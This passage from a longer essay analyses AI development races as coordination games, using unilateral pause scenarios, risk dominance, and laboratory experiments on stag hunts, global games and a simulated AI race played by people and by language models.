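| Race at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
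| Pause for 12 months | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Spend 5% of computing on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Cut capability research to 0.85%, with 25% on safety | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |
| Keep the leader's monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |

The first four columns assume that the danger ends for everyone once one country completes the takeoff, perhaps because it uses its AI to defend against the other's. Under that assumption, a unilateral pause removes nearly two thirds of the risk. If the follower still goes on to complete its own takeoff, the pause removes only five percentage points of a 99% risk. The case for pausing alone depends heavily on what the leader can do about its rival afterwards.

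More restraint can increase the total risk. A leader that cuts capability research to 0.85% barely keeps its lead, and its takeoff lasts 47 months, during which the follower's AI becomes the main danger. A monthly risk ceiling is even worse because it slows the leader late in the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up at high capability. Without a rival, the ceiling would cut the leader's own risk from 75% to 65%, but with a racing rival it raises the total risk from 80% to 97%.

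These are scenario numbers, and Gan takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. Competing American companies are usually less than six months apart. Gan's simpler formula, which assumes constant research speeds, gives a catch-up time of under four months for a follower that is three months behind and copies at the same rate. In the full model, a follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Under these assumptions, a company with a lead of weeks has almost no time to pause alone.

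Pausing alone may not be in the leader's interest even if it lowers total risk. In analysing agreements between the two countries, Gan assumes that pausing while the rival advances is the worst outcome for either. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances alone, 1.0 if both advance and 0.6 if it pauses alone. Pausing alone raises the chance of survival from 60% to 80% and saves development costs, but gives the rival all the strategic control.

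If the risk from joint racing were above 53% instead of 40%, and the other inputs stayed the same, a country whose rival races would do better by pausing. But a country whose rival pauses would still get 3.2 by racing, compared with 2.5 by pausing. This is a game of chicken, with two pure-strategy equilibria in which one country races and the other pauses. For pausing to be dominant, racing alone must also be risky enough that a country does better by pausing when its rival pauses. In Gan's example, this requires a risk above 34% when one country races and above roughly 58% when both do.

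A leader's willingness to pause alone can undermine an agreement. In Gan's model, countries deter cheating by threatening to resume racing if they catch each other at it. With the 80% risk from the takeoff scenario, a leader that discovered the follower secretly advancing would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat isn't credible and monitoring can't deter the follower. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of a joint pause, when safety research has made a race less deadly.

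## Do people switch where risk dominance predicts?

In the models so far, two identical developers switch from racing to slowing at the point where slowing becomes risk-dominant. Nobody has tested this on the people who run AI companies, but economists have tested it on students and online volunteers, who play for small sums in games with similar incentives. Their results give some idea of whether real people switch at a threshold and whether that threshold moves when acting alone costs more.

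### A global game with 15 players

The closest test is Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), *The Theory of Global Games on Test*. The details below are from their earlier version of the paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002). They ran 25 sessions of 15 participants each in Frankfurt and Barcelona.

Participants repeatedly chose between a sure payoff and a joint effort. The sure payoff, T, was 20 points in one half of the session and 50 in the other. The joint effort paid Y points if enough people joined and nothing otherwise. Y varied between 10 and 90 from one decision to the next, and fewer people had to join when Y was higher. Under the stricter of two rules, 8 of the 15 had to join when Y was 50, but only 3 when Y was 70.

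Joining the effort corresponds to slowing, taking the sure payoff to racing, and Y to the acceleration level. Someone who joined when too few others did gave up T and got nothing in return, so T is also the lone loss.

In 13 sessions, everybody saw Y. In the other 12, each participant saw only a private signal of Y that could be up to 10 points too high or too low, as in a global game.

Most people used a threshold. Each round contained ten decisions in random order, and about 92% of the time a participant's ten choices fitted a single sensible cutoff. By the last four rounds, at least 13 of the 15 people in every session behaved this way. They probably didn't arrive at a cutoff by repeatedly eliminating choices. Heinemann and colleagues point out that a cutoff is also the best reply to much cruder guesses about other people, including that they choose at random.

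The position of the threshold fits the theory less well. The table gives the average cutoffs in the last four rounds. "Best for all" is the cutoff that would give the group the highest payoff.

| Sure payoff and rule | Best for all | Predicted, private signals | Observed, private signals | Predicted, errors close to zero | Observed, everyone sees Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, looser rule | 20 | 32.4 | 29.8 | 33.3 | 26.3 |
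| 20, stricter rule | 20 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 44.0 | 37.8 |
| 50, looser rule | 50 | 61.0 | 55.2 | 60.0 | 53.0 |
| 50, stricter rule | 50 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 64.0 | 52.6 |

With private signals and a sure payoff of 20, statistical tests could not reject the prediction. In the other cases, people joined earlier than the theory predicts, which brought them closer to the best outcome for the group. When everyone saw Y, people's choices were consistent with a belief that each of the others would join with a probability of about two thirds. Heinemann and colleagues got that figure by fitting it to the choices, so it describes these participants but doesn't test a prediction.

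An earlier experiment by Antonio Cabrales, Rosemarie Nagel and Roc Armenter fit the theory better. As Heinemann and colleagues summarize it, players converged on the risk-dominant choice with or without private signals. But in that game the risk-dominant choice also had the better worst-case payoff, so the result doesn't show whether players were following risk dominance or simply being cautious.

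Groups in which everyone saw Y settled on cutoffs that were about 2.5 points lower than the other groups' cutoffs and at least as stable, even though common knowledge of Y allows several equilibria in theory. A trusted public measure of acceleration might therefore help developers to slow together without making them harder to predict. The experiment doesn't fully settle this, because its participants saw either Y or a private signal, while developers would have a public estimate and private information at the same time.

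### Wrong place, right direction

Heinemann and colleagues reject most of the exact predictions they tested, but they still defend the theory's predictions about how behaviour changes when the payoffs change (its comparative statics). With private signals, raising T from 20 to 50 raised the cutoff by 15 points under the stricter rule (the theory predicted 24) and by 25 points under the looser rule (predicted 29). Moving from the looser rule to the stricter one raised the cutoff by 12 points when T was 20 (predicted 9) and by 2 points when T was 50 (predicted 5).

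Simpler theories do worse on this measure. The rule would make no difference if people always chose what was best for the group, and the sure payoff would hardly matter if they looked only at the worst case.

This is a reasonable defence, and for AI policy the direction in which the threshold moves may be more useful than its exact location. A government that wants developers to slow sooner mainly needs to know that a smaller lone loss lowers the threshold. Nobody can measure the four payoffs well enough to use a precise θ*. However, raising T in this experiment increased the sure payoff whatever the others did, which means it raised both c and d in the payoff table. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the lone loss.

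### Changing only the payoff from acting alone

Dal Bó and colleagues did isolate it. In the main part of their new experiment, 70 students played 16 different stag hunts in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. Both players got 90 points if they cooperated and 60 if neither did. A player who cooperated alone got 10, 20, 30 or 40 points, depending on the game, so the lone loss ranged from 20 to 50. The partner who didn't cooperate got 25, 45, 65 or 85.

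The players knew all the payoffs, so they had no signal on which to base a cutoff. The experiment can still test whether most players come to cooperate once the required probability falls below 50%. The table shows the share of players who cooperated in the last round, with the required probability in brackets.

| Payoff from not cooperating when the partner does (c) | Lone loss 20 | Lone loss 30 | Lone loss 40 | Lone loss 50 |
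|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 97% (24%) | 96% (32%) | 91% (38%) | 57% (43%) |
| 45 | 96% (31%) | 80% (40%) | 40% (47%) | 19% (53%) |
| 65 | 84% (44%) | 36% (55%) | 20% (62%) | 10% (67%) |
| 85 | 50% (80%) | 21% (86%) | 11% (89%) | 9% (91%) |

In every row, cooperation falls from left to right as the loss from cooperating alone grows, even though the outcomes in both equilibria stay the same. This is the clearest laboratory support for the claim that the payoff from slowing alone matters even to developers who never receive it.

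Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for most people to cooperate. By the last round, though, it predicted the majority's choice quite well. A majority cooperated in seven of the eight games where cooperation was risk-dominant and in none of the other eight. The exception had a required probability of 47%, just below the 50% cutoff. The switch was much less sharp in the first round. In the second row, first-round cooperation fell from 84% to 43% as the lone loss rose, compared with 96% to 19% in the last round. People seem to learn to make the risk-dominant choice over the 15 rounds, and AI developers may not get that much practice.

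The effect of the lone loss also varied widely. When c was 45, cutting the lone loss from 40 to 30 raised cooperation from 40% to 80%. When c was 85, the same cut raised cooperation only from 11% to 21%, and a cut from 50 to 40 made almost no difference. If AI developers are far from the point where slowing becomes risk-dominant, a modest subsidy for those who slow down alone might achieve very little.

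### When the required probability is not enough

Dal Bó and colleagues also pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 participants. One of these, by Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck (2001), shows that the required probability does not fully explain players' choices. Its 192 participants each played one of three stag hunts for 75 rounds. In all three games, cooperating made sense only for a player at least 80% sure that the partner would cooperate, but the lone loss as a multiple of the gain from cooperating together differed between games.

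| Lone loss, as a multiple of the joint gain | Required probability | Cooperation in round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 80% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 55% |
| 8 | 80% | 31% |

The 71% also includes people in a later experiment who played the same game. If the required probability were all that mattered, the three groups should have behaved alike.

Battalio and colleagues set out to vary the optimization premium, the amount a player gains by choosing the better reply instead of the worse one. A follow-up, *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, separated this premium from the riskiness of the two choices, measured by how widely each choice's payoff can vary. Raising the premium alone had no effect on how often people cooperated, but making cooperation riskier relative to the alternative made them cooperate much less often. A higher premium did make people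 respond more reliably to what they had seen others do.

If that applies to AI companies, two industries with the same required probability could behave differently. Developers would be more reluctant to slow down in an industry where slowing alone could ruin them and racing would lead to much the same result whatever the rival did.

### The same payoffs, different groups

Groups that faced the same payoffs often ended up with very different rates of cooperation. In the game with a lone loss of 50 and c at 25, cooperation rose above 90% in one of Dal Bó and colleagues' sessions and fell below 20% in another. In Battalio and colleagues' middle game, it ranged from 13% to 88% across sessions by the eighth round. Cooperation was risk-dominant in the first game but not in the second, so a group's early experience can outweigh the payoffs.

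Dal Bó and colleagues also had another 134 students play only one of the 16 games, instead of all of them at once. These students cooperated considerably more, and they reached high levels of cooperation even in a game where cooperation was not risk-dominant. To test whether the complexity of playing 16 games explained the difference, the researchers gave other students a single game with five choices. Those students behaved much like the ones who had two choices, so complexity of that kind doesn't seem to be the reason.

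Past success can carry over from one game to the next. In Heinemann and colleagues' experiment, groups that began with a sure payoff of 50 later used a cutoff about 5 points lower when the sure payoff dropped to 20. A payoff of 50 puts the cutoff at high values of Y, where the joint effort needs fewer people, so these groups may have learned early that they could rely on one another. Similarly, Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) and an earlier study found that people who played a series of similar stag hunts converged on the payoff-dominant outcome once a convention emerged.

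Developers might therefore do better to start with restraint that is easy to coordinate, such as a short wait before using a new model, and attempt harder kinds later. But a failed first attempt could do lasting damage for the same reason.

Large groups do badly when they need everyone's cooperation. Heinemann and colleagues never saw a group settle on a cutoff that required more than 12 of its 15 members. They also describe experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Richard Beil in which a good outcome needed every member. Pairs reached that outcome, but groups of 14 to 16 fell back on the choice with the best worst case. This fits the earlier result that the threshold rises with each additional developer if a single racer can spoil the slowdown. The handful of frontier developers falls between these two group sizes.

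People don't always play toward an outcome even when it is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports a two-player game with such an outcome, in which only half of the participants chose the strategy leading to it.

### An AI race in the laboratory

All these games used neutral labels. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked people recruited online to act as companies in a technology race. Their main regressions cover 338 participants.

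Two participants competed in each race. In every round, each chose Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end won 100 points, and tied companies shared the prize.

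Unsafe choices also raised the risk of a setback, which wiped out everything a winner had earned. A winner that had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, p, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner that had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. The loser faced no risk of a setback.

Suppose first that each player simply picks one kind of development for the whole race. Over nine rounds, the expected payoffs are:

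| This player's payoff | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always Unsafe** | 121.6(1 − p) | 68(1 − p) |

Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that both players choosing Safe and both choosing Unsafe are equilibria of this simplified game when p is between 51.5% and 92.1%. They don't ask which equilibrium is risk-dominant, but by the even-odds test, Safe is when 59 + 5.4 is more than 189.6(1 − p), or when p is above about 66%. The 60% group is below that threshold and the 90% group is above it.

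| Maximum risk p | Confidence in the rival that Safe requires | Risk-dominant choice | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None is enough | Unsafe (always better) | 64.0% |
| 60% | 68% | Unsafe | 55.8% |
| 90% | 3% | Safe | 56.4% |

The required confidence falls from 68% to 3% between the last two groups, so behaviour should have changed greatly. It hardly changed, and the difference was far from statistically significant.

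The 10% group chose Unsafe more often, but the groups also differed in nationality, which weakens the evidence that people were responding to risk. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in choices is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality and other personal characteristics.

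### Why the race is not a clean test

The calculation assumes that players commit to one choice, but the participants watched each other and could change course every round. Against a rival that always chooses Safe, a player can choose Unsafe once, then Safe for the rest of the race, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with p at 90%, that player faces a setback risk of only 10% and expects about 99 points instead of 59. Always choosing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium once players can vary their choices, so the line at 66% applies to a simpler game than the one the participants played.

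The risk of a setback in this experiment also fell only on the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone, including a developer that had slowed. A player could avoid the danger by staying slightly behind, which would not protect a developer in a real race.

These differences don't fully explain the result, though. Fernández Domingos and Han also analyse a version in which players can copy the rival's last move. At 60%, the equilibrium strategies still lead to Unsafe play. At 90%, the only equilibrium strategy is to start with Safe and then copy. Two players who did so would never choose Unsafe, but real participants chose it more than half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han reproduce the general pattern with a model of strategies spreading through a population, but the model fits best when payoffs influence that spread only weakly. So the experiment counts against the idea that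 people respond closely to such payoffs, though it provides little evidence about the exact threshold.

The rival's previous move mattered more than the maximum risk. In one of the main regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen it. This looks like a stag hunt, in which players race because the other side does. But some of the association may come from differences between pairs. In a model that allows for these differences, the estimate is smaller and not quite statistically significant.

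The evidence that falling behind leads people to choose Unsafe is more fragile than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the player in front was less likely to choose Unsafe next, but this result is barely significant in one version of the regression and not significant in another. The pattern also does not hold after a player's own Unsafe move. Fernández Domingos and Han say they did not plan these analyses in advance.

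### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race and added races with up to five competitors. Before interpreting any choices, they tested the models with 41 questions about the game's rules, its payoffs and the state of the race.

Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated expected payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic changed their later choices. Changing the form of their answers could also change their choices, even though the game was the same. A player who was comparing payoffs would make the same choice whatever the options were called.

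The models had no common strategy either. Two models that chose Unsafe about equally often overall could respond quite differently to risk, to the rival's last move and to being behind. Adding competitors had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe. The human participants were more varied than the models. Pham and colleagues limit their findings to the models and prompts they tested and don't treat language models as substitutes for people. A simulated race between models is therefore poor evidence of where executives would switch.

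### Can caution reverse the prediction?

As the earlier square-root calculation showed, caution can raise how confident a developer must be that the other will slow before it slows too. Caution can also change which choice is risk-dominant, as in an example from Pease and Whitmeyer. Using the developers' payoff notation, a is 16, b is 0, c is 7 and d is 8. At even odds, slowing is worth 8 and racing 7.5, so slowing is risk-dominant. If the developers value each payoff by its square root, slowing is worth 2 and racing about 2.74, so racing is risk-dominant. The probability that the other developer will slow must then be at least 68%, up from 47%, for slowing to be worth as much as racing.

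Something similar happens when players learn over time. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) models a large population whose members occasionally revise their choices and sometimes make mistakes. In the long run, a risk-neutral population spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant outcome. Sufficiently cautious players end up at the outcome with the best worst case, and sufficiently risk-loving players end up at the payoff-dominant outcome. In Pease and Whitmeyer's example, the worst case is 7 for racing and 0 for slowing, so players who are cautious enough would end up racing.

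In the laboratory, however, attitudes to risk have made little difference. Dal Bó and colleagues paid some participants in chances to win $35, with each point they earned raising their chance by one percentage point. Someone who wants the best chance of winning should maximize expected points, however much they dislike risk. In the first round, these participants behaved differently from the others in only three of the 16 games, and by the last round there were no significant differences. Fernández Domingos and Han had each participant choose one of six gambles before the race, and that choice didn't predict who would develop unsafely.

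So risk aversion probably doesn't explain why people depart from the theory in these experiments. It could still matter for AI companies, because people who are relaxed about losing $35 may feel differently about losing a business.

### Why talking may not move the threshold

Heinemann and colleagues did not let participants communicate, and the eight experiments that Dal Bó and colleagues pooled had no communication before play. But AI developers often issue statements. Applied to them, Aumann's objection to such talk is that a developer planning to race would also urge its rival to slow.

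Morris and Shin represent the racer's gain by adding an extra payoff, δ (delta), to the simple global game with a lone penalty of 1. Each player gets δ whenever the other slows:

| This developer's payoff | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It slows** | θ + δ | θ − 1 |
| **It races** | δ | 0 |

A developer receives δ regardless of its own choice, so without communication the threshold stays at ½. But fully honest reports can lead to the best joint outcome only if δ is zero or negative.

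For AI developers, δ is c − d, the amount a racer gains when its rival slows. In the worked example with market shares and a catastrophe, this is sV + (1 − f)xK, which is always positive. At θ = 5 it is 180, with 100 from the rival's customers and 80 from the lower danger. The gain from lower danger grows as acceleration rises, so a racer gains more from a rival's restraint when AI research is more dangerous. This makes the racer's warnings harder to trust when they matter most.

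In half of Dal Bó and colleagues' games, by contrast, a player who doesn't cooperate gets 60 if the partner doesn't either, but only 25 or 45 if the partner does. A request to cooperate would be more believable in these games, because a player who planned not to cooperate would have no reason to make it. It is hard to see why a racing AI company would be worse off if its rival slowed down.

Morris and Shin add that repeated play and other institutions often let players do better than these one-time games imply. An outside evaluator is one such institution. If outside evaluators worked inside each company, measured acceleration and reported it to the other companies, a developer could no longer exaggerate its own reading, and its rivals would not have to guess why it shared the reading.
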